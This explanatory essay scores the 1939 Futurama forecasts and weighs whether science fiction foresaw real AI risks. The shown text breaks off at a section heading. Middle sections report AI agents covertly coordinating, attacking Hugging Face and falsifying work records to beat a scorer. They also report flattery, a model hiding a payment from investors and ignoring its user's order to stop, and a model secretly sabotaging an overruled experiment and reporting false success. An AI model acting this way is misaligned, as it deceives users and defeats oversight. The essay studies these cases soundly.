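# Why science fiction anticipated some AI risks and why forecasts of technology often fail

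## What the 1939 World's Fair predicted, and how a forecast is scored

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines people will build, when those machines will work, and how common they will become in everyday life. Companies and governments rely on it, though its record is uneven at best. Science fiction writers want to tell a good story and usually don't claim to predict the real future. Yet some stories written decades before modern artificial intelligence (AI) describe failures that engineers have since met in working systems, such as a machine that follows its instructions in a way its makers never intended, which researchers now call misalignment. Over the same decades, many confident forecasts by experts and companies were wrong.

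There are three main explanations for the stories' success. The writers may have reasoned soundly about machines that pursue goals. Readers may remember the few stories that came true and forget the rest, which is a selection effect. Or the stories may have influenced the engineers who read them and the AI systems trained on text that included them. Choosing among these explanations and comparing writers with professional forecasters both require an agreed way to decide when a statement about the future has come true. General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair shows how difficult this can be.

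### What visitors saw

Norman Bel Geddes, a stage and industrial designer, created the Futurama for General Motors (GM) as a model landscape of nearly an acre, with half a million buildings and more than a million trees. Visitors rode over it in moving armchairs while a recorded voice described the scene, and they left wearing a badge that read "I Have Seen the Future". *Futurama* (Miller, 2020) puts the final cost at $7 million, against a first budget of $2 million. The polling company Gallup found in May 1939 that it was the most popular exhibit at the fair. By Bel Geddes's count, about five million people took the sixteen-minute ride in the first summer.

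The exhibit was set in 1960 and was mostly about roads, though people often recall it as a promise of flying cars by 2020. GM's promotional film, described in The Public Domain Review's *To New Horizons* (2016), presents the world of 1960, and Burgess, in *futurama, autogeddon*, quotes its narrator on "this 1960 drama of transportation progress". *Magic Motorways*, the book Bel Geddes published in 1940 to explain the exhibit, is almost entirely about roads: how to separate streams of traffic, how to cross a mountain range without slowing down, and how to let city workers live in the country.

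Aircraft take up little of the book. An imaginary visitor approaches the city of 1960 by air, mainly so that Bel Geddes can describe the street plan from above, and lands at a circular airport about nine miles from the centre. Later descriptions of the model mention rooftop platforms for individual flying machines. The boldest claim, a single sentence near the end, is that if transport kept advancing as it had, the average person in 1960 would be "flying about in a small mosquito plane, a roadster of the air". The popular memory therefore has some basis, but the vehicle was a small private aeroplane, and Bel Geddes expected it sixty years before the date in the legend.

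GM presented a sequel, Futurama II, at the 1964 New York fair. According to Subrealism, a blog that cites no source for the date, the sequel depicted life sixty years ahead, in 2024. Its scenes included a Moon base, an Antarctic weather station, an undersea hotel and road-building in the jungle. Someone who half remembered 2024 and confused the two fairs could arrive at "2020", but no source settles where that date came from. It could also have come from the film *Blade Runner* (1982), which showed flying cars in the Los Angeles of 2019, or from Uber's 2017 announcement that it would demonstrate flying taxis by 2020.

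### Scoring the claims

GM and Bel Geddes made dozens of statements about 1960. The table compares ten of them with federal counts or the public record. The car total comes from a GM booklet, quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Futurama, City of 1960*, and the other nine statements come from the book.

| Claim about 1960 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A national network of motorways without crossings | Congress funded one in 1956; about a quarter was open by the end of 1960 | Half |
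| The motorways stay outside every city | Engineers ran many of them through city centres | Miss |
| Separate lanes for 50, 75 and 100 miles an hour | Nobody built them | Miss |
| Automatic control, compulsory in all cars | Working prototypes only | Miss |
| 38 million cars | About 62 million cars, or 74 million vehicles of all kinds | Miss, far too low |
| Motor traffic doubles in twenty years | Miles driven rose about 2.4 times | Hit |
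| The population grows by 15 million | It grew by about 47 million | Miss, far too low |
| The average person flies a small plane | Roughly 75,000 private and business aircraft for 180 million people | Miss |
| Artificial fibres become a major industry | They did | Hit |
| Home cooling is as common as home heating | About one home in eight had air conditioning | Miss |

People praise the motorway claim, but its score depends on the wording. A forecast that Americans would commit themselves to a national motorway system by 1960 came true four years early, while a forecast that they would be driving on a complete system in 1960 would have missed by decades. The details were also wrong. Bel Geddes argued that a great motorway should not cut through a city, and his map shows every route in open country, with feeder roads to the towns. The federal Bureau of Public Roads had a rival plan at the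 time for 26,700 miles of improved highway that would enter and cross all the large cities. Bel Geddes rejected that plan, but it is much closer to what the United States built.

He wrote that drivers could go from San Francisco to New York in twenty-four hours on roads with a top speed of 100 miles an hour. That was impossible, because a car going 100 miles an hour for twenty-four hours would cover 2,400 miles, and the two cities are more than 2,500 miles apart in a straight line.

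The booklet forecast 38 million "motorcars" for 1960, almost a third more than in 1940. That implies about 29 million in 1940, which is close to the count of passenger cars alone, so the fairer comparison is with the roughly 62 million passenger cars on American registers in 1960. The usual comparison is with all 74 million registered motor vehicles, including trucks and buses, which makes the forecast about half the true figure. Even by the fairer comparison, it is odd that the world's largest car maker underestimated its own market by more than a third in an exhibit that promoted cars.

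The automated highway got the most attention at the time. In GM's narration, experts in a traffic control tower told drivers by radio when they could safely change lanes. Bel Geddes went further in the book, proposing devices in the car and the road that would hold each car in its lane and bring it to the right speed before it changed lanes, so that a driver could safely take his hands off the wheel. Drivers in 1960 would still blunder, he wrote, but "they all stay out of the ditch". The University of Texas at Austin's *Job 384, Magic Motorways Book, 1938-1956* notes that reviewers paid more attention to this vision than to the book's more modest ideas, such as small cars for city use and car parks where commuters could change to a train. GM had a working prototype of an automatic highway by 1960, but no public road used one. More than 36,000 people died on American roads that year, compared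 with the 32,400 a year that Bel Geddes had called a scandal in 1940. A forecaster can be right that a machine will work and wrong by generations about when the public will adopt it.

### GM wanted the roads

Unlike most forecasters, GM influenced the outcome it forecast. Rejeski's *Who Needs Futurists When You Have The World's Fair* cites a calculation by Miller McClintock, a traffic researcher at Harvard, who estimated two years before the fair that Americans would buy five to ten million more cars if the country had an efficient street system. The growth figure in GM's booklet, about nine million cars, falls inside that range. No source establishes whether GM took its figure from McClintock, but one would expect such a figure in a sales pitch for roads.

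Long-distance motorways needed promoting because there was little sign of demand for them. Rejeski reports that in 1940 only about 2,500 cars a day left the Pacific coast for points east of Idaho, Nevada and Arizona, and fewer than 400 came the other way. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, toured the exhibit, found it beautiful, and doubted that anyone could raise the money. The Bureau of Public Roads had concluded that tolls on such roads would not even cover their upkeep.

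Miller calls Futurama propaganda for the car industry and for government, with the narrow aim of getting new highways built. He also quotes E. L. Doctorow's novel *World's Fair* (1985), in which a father explains to his son that GM is telling the public to build highways so that GM can sell cars. Places Journal's *Rethinking the Interstates* interprets the exhibit's highways as a monument to the partnership between business and government that began in the early New Deal.

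It is less clear how much the exhibit helped bring the roads about. Gallup credits it directly, saying the show was so popular that President Roosevelt asked Bel Geddes for advice, and that this led to the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1944. Miller attributes the decisive law, the 1956 act that supplied the money, to lobbying by the car industry and its allies since the 1920s. Miller's account fits the dates better. By the time *Magic Motorways* appeared, two bills for national superhighways had already come before Congress, in 1938 and 1939, and the Bureau had drawn up its own network. The exhibit probably helped popularize an existing proposal. Either way, GM's best prediction was partly a statement of what GM was trying to get, and a company with money and allies can sometimes make its own predictions come true.

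Bel Geddes wrote that he had "arbitrarily" dated the system ahead to 1960 and that engineers could build it at once. An arbitrary date doesn't help predict when something will happen.

### The aircraft that never became a car

The idea of a family aircraft was older than the fair. Glenn Curtiss, an American aviation pioneer, exhibited a car with detachable wings in 1917. In the 1920s Henry Ford had his engineers build a tiny single-seat plane that the press compared to the Model T, but he dropped it after a test pilot died. In the 1930s the federal Bureau of Air Commerce tried to persuade manufacturers to design an aeroplane that would sell for $700. These projects all assumed that the aeroplane would follow the car, which had gone from a rich man's toy to a household possession in about thirty years.

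The analogy seemed to hold briefly after the Second World War. The country had trained many pilots, and American factories built about 35,000 light aircraft in 1946, but they built only about a tenth as many in 1949. Several inventors also built flying cars. The best known is Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, which first flew in 1949 and won federal approval in 1956. Taylor made about half a dozen. From then on, entertainment, especially the cartoon series *The Jetsons* (1962), was the main reason each new generation expected flying cars.

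Physics supplied one obstacle. Wheels hold a car up at almost no cost in energy, whereas a hovering aircraft has to hold itself up by throwing air downwards. The least power that can do this is

P = √(W³ / 2ρA)

where W is the aircraft's weight in newtons, ρ the density of the air and A the area that its rotors sweep. Take a machine of 1,000 kilograms whose rotors sweep ten square metres, about the size of a parking space. It needs roughly 200 kilowatts just to stay where it is, before any losses. A family car cruising on a motorway needs about 20. Larger rotors help (four times the area halves the power), but a machine with larger rotors no longer fits in a street, and small rotors that spin fast are loud. Wings need far less power than rotors, and they need a runway, which puts the owner back at an airport nine miles from town.

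The other obstacles were cost, safety and traffic control. A new four-seat plane in 1960 cost around four times as much as an ordinary new car. If the engine fails, a driver can coast to a stop, but a pilot has to find somewhere to land. In recent decades American private flying has had about one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours flown, more than twenty times the hourly rate for driving. A busy runway handles perhaps fifty take-offs and landings an hour, while one motorway lane carries about 2,000 cars.

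Bel Geddes predicted that the average person would fly a mosquito plane, but his own book contained the main argument against it. Two hundred pages earlier, he had spent a whole chapter on the failings of the average driver, who needs three-quarters of a second to react, may have poor eyesight without knowing it, and sometimes drinks. He attributed nine in ten accidents to human failure, and noted that airlines chose and trained their pilots carefully.

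Electric air taxis, small craft with several rotors that take off vertically, have eased the problems of noise and pilot skill. China's aviation regulator certified a pilotless two-seater from the company EHang in 2023, and in 2025 it licensed two operators to carry paying passengers. In the United States, the two leading makers, Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation, had not won full certification by the end of 2025, and Joby was planning to open its first service in Dubai during 2026. Two German makers, Lilium and Volocopter, had filed for insolvency in late 2024. All of these companies set out to offer taxi rides between fixed landing sites with a professional in charge, so even if they all succeeded, the average person still would not be flying a personal aircraft.

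### Forecast, plan, story, conditional warning

Miller says that Futurama was "not quite a forecast" and that nobody can really judge its accuracy. This is reasonable for the exhibit as a whole but too generous to its parts, because Bel Geddes and GM mixed four kinds of statement that succeed and fail in different ways.

A *forecast* is a claim about the future definite enough to be judged right or wrong later, and it usually has a date. The figure of 38 million cars in 1960 was a forecast. A *plan* states what someone intends to do or wants others to do. The motorway map, the three lane speeds and the rule that every car must carry automatic controls were all plans. A plan that nobody carries out has failed, but it was not wrong about the world as the car forecast was. A *story* presents events without asserting that they will happen. The visitor whose plane banks over glass towers in 1960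 belongs to a story, so Bel Geddes was not mistaken just because no such visitor arrived.

A *conditional warning* is a claim that if a certain kind of machine exists, a certain failure can follow. It gives no date. In *Magic Motorways*, Bel Geddes complained that highway departments build more roads where traffic is already heavy, which only encourages more traffic between the same crowded centres. His complaint implies a conditional warning that if a country builds its fast roads where traffic is already heavy, the roads will fill up. In 2011 the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner measured the effect in American cities and found that driving rises about in proportion to the miles of motorway. The warning proved more accurate than nearly all of the book's dated predictions.

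One such case proves little, since a reader who searches 300 pages for a good warning will probably find one. The categories still matter for scoring. The first four rows of the table are plans, and only the other six are forecasts. Anyone who counts the motorways as a forecasting success for Bel Geddes should also count the 100-mile-an-hour lanes as a failure, or leave both out.

### Hit rate, base rate, calibration and the Brier score

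The simplest measure of a forecaster is the *hit rate*, the share of a set of forecasts that a judge marks correct. Two of the six forecasts in the table are correct, a hit rate of 33%. But whoever picks the set can change the rate. It drops to two in seven if we add the book's prediction that clothes would become so cheap that nobody would bother to launder them, and rises again if we add its prediction of washing machines that need no rubbing. A hit rate is informative only when the judge has included every forecast in a source, or a fair sample, and has defined success before looking at the outcomes.

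A hit rate also has to be compared with the *base rate*, which is how often such a claim would come true by chance or if things went on as before. Both hits in the table are weak by this standard, because a reader of the business pages could have made the same forecasts. American motor traffic had grown severalfold in the twenty years before 1940, so a doubling over the next twenty would be slower growth than in the recent past. Rayon was already a large industry, and nylon stockings went on sale across the country in the year the book came out.

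Choosing the base rate takes judgement, because a forecast can depend heavily on how far back the forecaster looks. The number of cars in the United States grew by about a fifth during the 1930s, and two more decades at that pace would have led to about 39 million in 1960, almost exactly GM's figure. But from 1920 to 1940 the number more than tripled, and the same growth again would have meant over 90 million. The actual number in 1960 was between the two.

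A hit rate counts each claim as either right or wrong, but careful forecasters give probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred different events and about seventy occur, the forecaster is well calibrated. If only fifty occur, the forecaster is overconfident. A judge needs dozens of forecasts from the same person to say much about calibration, because an event with a 70% chance can fail to happen without the forecast being a mistake.

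The usual way to put a number on a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster in 1940 gave a 70% chance that the average American would fly a private plane by 1960, and a 70% chance that Congress would fund a national motorway system by then. The first did not happen, so it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The second did, so it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The average is 0.29. Someone who claimed to know nothing and answered 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

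Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect an average score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, where p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction worsens the average score, and confident errors worsen it most. Bel Geddes gave no probabilities. If one reads his six forecasts as certainties, each miss scores 1 and each hit 0, for an average of 0.67. That reading is harsh, because he often wrote "may" or "probably". Such words make old predictions hard to score, since one reader takes "may" as 20% and another as 60%.

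A low Brier score can mislead too. If only one in ten dated claims about new machines comes true on time, a forecaster who says "10%" every time will be perfectly calibrated and average 0.09. That score looks excellent, but the forecaster doesn't know which machines will arrive. The score to beat is therefore the one a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate on the same questions.

The hit rate and the Brier score are of little use for judging a conditional warning, because it has no date or probability attached and is neither right nor wrong until someone builds the machine it describes. Once the machine exists, a judge can check whether the failure occurs and whether it occurs for the reason the author gave. The second test is stricter, because an author who writes about enough disasters will match a real one by luck, but is much less likely to get the mechanism right by luck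 as well.

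## The case that science fiction reasoned its way to real AI risks

An author who writes about a thinking machine can skip the hardest engineering by assuming that the machine works, then ask what it will do with its instructions. The trouble comes from the instructions, so answering takes no knowledge of valves, transistors or neural networks, and a careful writer could do it in 1940 as well as an engineer can today. Any short order leaves out most of what the person giving it wants. A weak machine can do little harm as a result, but a more capable one can find more ways to carry out the order, and some of them will fit its wording but defeat its purpose.

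Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, took a similar view while computers were still new. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962), she argued that fiction about computers was more valuable for its treatment of social and moral questions than for its depictions of future computers.

If the writers did reason soundly, real machines should fail for roughly the reasons that the stories give. The stories pass that test unevenly.

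### Revolt and dependence

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are organic, and a factory sells them as cheap workers. They take over nearly all human labour, and people stop having children. Governments buy robots as soldiers. The managers keep up production because customers keep ordering. In the end the robots organise and kill everyone except one man, a builder who still works with his hands.

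The loss of work in the play happens slowly, so no single incident can confirm it. The revolt has a closer counterpart in an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software, and it had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

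METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran the inquiry with Redwood Research, another safety group. The agents that started the trouble usually had tasks that were impossible because of an accident in the test's design, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. In a short summary of the investigation (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood says that the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also examine how they had got their answers. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place the check the agents were trying to evade.

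Unlike Čapek's robots, which want to rule, these agents were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and at least one refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wrote that people had predicted such an event in outline long ago, but that the commenter had not foreseen details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. In *R.U.R.*, Čapek likewise foresaw machines acting together, but not why they would do it.

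These findings come from a narrow inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and says it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

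The inquiry also illustrates a danger that Samuel Butler, an English writer, described in 1863 while farming sheep in New Zealand. That June, The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". People had invented machines to serve them, he wrote, yet more people every day spent their lives feeding, repairing and improving the machines. He thought machines could come to rule people without hostility, treating them kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would depend on human care. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

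Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* notes that the letter became the "Book of the Machines" in Butler's satirical 1872 novel, *Erewhon*. Butler worried there that many people would accept a future as well-kept domestic animals. Those chapters open with an argument that nothing rules out machine consciousness, although Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, a history of AI in film, claims that he barely touched on the subject. His point about dependence doesn't require conscious machines, since a society can become unable to give up machines that feel nothing.

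The METR investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. They gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. According to a LessWrong comment, the model that did most of this reading had itself played a minor part in the attack. People who can no longer check machines without the help of machines are in something like the position Butler described. But Butler was writing about the fate of a species over ages, while these investigators were short of time, and a larger team with several months could have read far more of the records without AI help.

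### A robot that cannot decide

Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and he gave his own robots three laws. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Under the third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov then had to find plots in which the robots followed the laws and something still went wrong, which made his stories unusually close to reasoning from premises.

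The clearest example is "Runaround" (1942). Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects their station from the Sun. Donovan tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. He gives the order casually and doesn't mention that their lives depend on it. Speedy is an expensive new model, so the manufacturer has strengthened his Third Law to protect the investment. Volcanic gas around the pool can corrode his body. Hours later the engineers find him running in a circle around the pool, talking nonsense.

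Asimov explains this as a balance between two drives, and although he gives no formula it is easy to write one. Let *a* be the strength of the order, which is the same everywhere. Let *b* be the weight that the manufacturer gave to self-preservation, and suppose the danger at a distance *r* from the pool is k/r², so that it rises as Speedy gets closer. The two drives cancel where

a = bk/r², or r = √(bk/a)

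If Speedy gets closer to the pool than the balance point, self-preservation outweighs the order and he backs away. Farther out, the order is stronger and he turns back towards the pool. Neither drive stops him moving sideways, so he circles. If the balance point is a hundred metres from the pool, an order four times as strong would bring him to fifty. That figure assumes the danger falls with the square of the distance, which is only a convenient choice, because any danger that fades steadily with distance can produce a ring.

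The engineers first try to shift the balance by throwing acid that gives off more of the harmful gas. This increases *k*, but Speedy only settles at a greater distance. Then Powell walks out into heat that will soon kill him. The danger to his life triggers the First Law, which overrides both of the other drives, and Speedy rescues him. The engineers then send Speedy to a different pool with a much firmer order, and he returns with the selenium.

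Under Asimov's laws as written, obedience outranks self-preservation, so Speedy should walk into the gas however casual the order was. He stalls because his makers built the ranking out of drives of varying strength and then adjusted one of them for a commercial reason, so his behavior no longer matches the written laws.

OpenAI described a related problem eighty-three years later. In the late stages of training a chat model, the model writes responses, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Several changes in the update had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but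 OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

In both cases the makers changed a weight for a sensible reason and upset a balance they had relied on. The cases differ in when the weights apply. Speedy's drives compete while he runs, whereas OpenAI's signals competed during training, so the model's habits were already settled when it reached the public. A firmer order could not have fixed those habits, although OpenAI did reduce the problem with new standing instructions before it withdrew the update.

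### Telling people what they want to hear

Another Asimov story, "Liar!" (1941), is about the habit that GPT-4o acquired. A manufacturing accident produces a mind-reading robot, Herbie. He falsely tells the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she loves returns her feelings, and he falsely tells an ambitious mathematician that he will soon have the director's job. Herbie lies because he knows what each person hopes to hear and counts disappointment as an injury, which the First Law forbids him to cause. When Calvin discovers the truth, she asks him a question that will hurt someone whether or not he answers, and his mind breaks down. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, uses the story to show that a rule against harm gives no guidance when every option does some harm.

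The GPT-4o update also made ChatGPT try to please its users. OpenAI says that it flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

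OpenAI's account of why it missed the problem supports Asimov's diagnosis in one respect. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. People will also give good ratings to a liar who tells them what they hope to hear. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Herbie makes the same mistake when he lies to spare people immediate pain and ignores the greater pain they will feel when the lie comes out.

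But Herbie can read minds, and he lies knowingly to obey a safety rule. GPT-4o could not read minds, and customer ratings pushed it towards flattery. Nothing OpenAI published shows that it withheld truths it knew. Asimov identified what happens when a machine serves a person's immediate reaction, but he was wrong about where the pressure to do so would come from.

### Too helpful and too protective

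Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) is set in a country where every home has a "logic", a screen and keyboard connected to shared stores of information. A manufacturing fault leads one logic to combine everything in the stores and turn off the filters that block dangerous questions. Joe, as the narrator calls it, has no ill will and only wants to be useful. Soon any logic will explain how to commit an undetectable murder, or answer a small child's questions about sex. The authorities can't shut the system down because the whole economy runs on it. The narrator, a repairman, traces the fault to Joe and unplugs it.

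*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version of the same helpfulness. The paper tested AI models in simulated workplaces for serious failures. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. It sent eleven investors notices with a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, then removed the payment from the record at his request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes.

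The likeness to Joe is limited, because Joe's fault removed the filters for everybody at once. GPT-5.5 was still cautious enough to recognise the problem and refuse to send the notice in another run of the same scenario. Lynch and colleagues also searched for situations that would produce failures, so their results are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Real criminals do get this kind of help, though. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least seventeen organisations.

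Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes the opposite problem. Its robots, the humanoids, exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they take the last part literally. They stop people from driving, using sharp tools and playing rough sports. They drug unhappy people or operate on their brains. After their inventor tries to destroy them, they operate on him too. The rule sets no threshold for acceptable risk, and nearly every activity carries some risk, so a machine that follows the rule ends up forbidding almost everything.

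Asimov reached a gentler version of this in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), which Deseret News retells. The Machines that run the world economy in 2052 begin to make small errors that cause losses for members of a group opposed to the Machines. Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity is safest under their control, so they are quietly weakening their opponents. She thinks this is wonderful, though the politician she is advising finds it horrible.

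In their invented company, Lynch and colleagues saw a small-scale case of an AI putting protection ahead of obedience. In a further run, GPT-5.5 helped the founder, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed information from his laptop to the lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors anyway. Lynch and colleagues count this as misalignment because the model acted against its user in a way nobody had authorised. Williamson's humanoids protect people from their own choices, whereas GPT-5.5 was protecting other people from a swindler. Many readers would take its side, which makes the failure harder to train away than anything in Williamson's story.

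### Conflicting orders

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in an antenna unit, but the two astronauts who are awake can find nothing wrong with it. They agree in private to disconnect HAL if it has made a mistake. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the last man back aboard.

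The film never clearly explains why HAL tries to kill the crew. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with the director Stanley Kubrick, gave a reason in his novel of the same year and spelled it out in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's basic purpose was to process information accurately and conceal nothing, but government officials ordered it to hide the real aim of the mission from the two astronauts who were awake. HAL could not obey both instructions while they were asking questions. If the crew died, HAL would have nobody left to deceive, and it already had orders to complete the mission alone if the crew could not.

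Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) reads HAL as a warning about obedience, a machine that followed the logic of its mission to the point of murder. Clarke gives a more specific explanation in his books, though it is not in the film. A perfectly obedient machine with consistent orders would have caused no trouble, and the danger came from officials who added a secret instruction without asking how it fitted with the rest.

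In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a model came close to HAL's behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main research agent on a fictional project, objected to an experiment. The project leader overruled it and restricted its posting in the discussion. Gemini then secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, and reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in nineteen of twenty runs, eleven times in secret. Of the eleven other models, only one acted in secret, and it did so once.

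Gemini remarked in twelve of the twenty runs that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in a real laboratory. Its conduct also had a different cause from HAL's. Nobody had ordered Gemini to keep a secret, and its orders conflicted with its own objection, whereas HAL's makers had built the conflict into the orders themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer, while HAL hid the truth from people who trusted it.

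Unlike the pulp stories, *2001* was also made with advice from scientists. Kubrick consulted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good had written that the first machine more intelligent than any human would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Clarke's novel credits both men with the work that led to HAL.

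Some of the foresight in *2001* may therefore have come from its expert advisers. That weakens the claim that storytellers saw what scientists missed, but it supports the broader claim that the stories rest on sound reasoning. Neither adviser seems to have supplied the plot, and Clarke seems to have come up with the conflict over secrecy himself. Asimov, who was training as a chemist when he wrote "Liar!" and "Runaround", had no such advisers.

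### The same argument as science

The best evidence that the stories contain an argument is that a scientist used it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with Butler's warning. He thought people had dismissed it too easily because they assumed a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it. As a counterexample, he described a program that learned to play draughts and could beat the man who wrote it after ten to twenty hours of practice.

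Wiener then argued that a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. An off switch doesn't help an operator who doesn't know when to use it. He compared this to a disease in which the patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are. The sorcerer's apprentice of the fable, who enchants a broom to carry water, would have drowned before he found the spell to stop it.

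Wiener's example was a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt because the factory makes far more bottles than he can sell. Some invented figures show how the mistake can stay hidden. Suppose customers will buy 1,000 bottles a day at ten cents each, and each bottle costs six cents to make. A factory that can make only 800 a day earns $32, and raising its output to 1,000 raises the profit to $40. Up to that point, making more bottles also makes more money. A factory that makes 3,000 takes in $100, spends $180 and loses $80 a day. The instruction to maximize output was wrong from the start, but it does no harm until the factory can make more bottles than it can sell.

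Wiener then turned to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener observed that magic in such tales grants wishes literally. He thought the same result was likely wherever two very different agents work together and one has an incomplete account of what the other wants. He wrote that if people use a machine they can't interrupt in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He applied this to a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while destroying the country.

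In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether thinking machines that get out of hand were just science fiction. He replied that the danger was real and came mainly from intellectual laziness.

The Hugging Face incident fits Wiener's account better than it fits any of the stories. The agents pursued a score meant to measure a skill, and on the impossible tasks the score stopped reflecting that skill. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, while METR's explanation appeared more than six weeks later. But the comparison with literal-minded magic fails, because METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. AISafety.info notes that some researchers consider literal misreadings less likely now, because language models appear to understand what people mean. OpenAI left the origins of the agents'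 behaviour outside the inquiry, so Wiener's diagnosis of a badly chosen purpose is plausible but unproven.

Wiener put no date on any of his warnings. He passed on an estimate from friends in the field that a machine would play master-level chess in ten to twenty-five years, but declined to make his own because he was not a chess expert.

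## The case that the successes are picked out in hindsight

Anyone who compares Asimov's "Liar!" with GPT-4o's flattery has chosen both already knowing the outcome. Asimov published more than thirty stories about robots, and far fewer people cite the one in which a robot decides that humans are too feeble to have built it and starts to worship a power converter. A sceptic would say that this selection explains the apparent foresight. Writers produced thousands of stories, readers remember the few that later events resembled, and many of the plots were vague enough to fit a wide range of events.

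There are many stories to choose from. For *Where to Search For Life*, Stanway (2026) searched scanned copies of eight science fiction magazines in the Internet Archive. The collections hold about 3,150 files, including duplicates, which probably cover more than 2,500 separate issues. At a rough guess of five stories an issue, that makes over 12,000 stories. If one in twenty were about a thinking machine, there would be about 600, not counting novels, films and television. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces imagined intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*.

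Stanway, an astrophysicist, wrote her paper as an April Fools' joke. She counts how often the magazines mention each constellation and proposes that astronomers look for life in the favourites, such as Andromeda and Orion, because science fiction has a good record of prediction. She then suggests that aliens in hiding might use mental powers to keep people from thinking about the aliens' home. On that theory, astronomers should also search the constellations that writers rarely mention, such as Lacerta and Scutum, so a discovery in either group would prove her right. She also cites popular articles with titles like "7 science fiction inventions that became reality". Such lists leave out the number of attempts, so nobody can work out a hit rate from them.

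### The arithmetic of a lucky match

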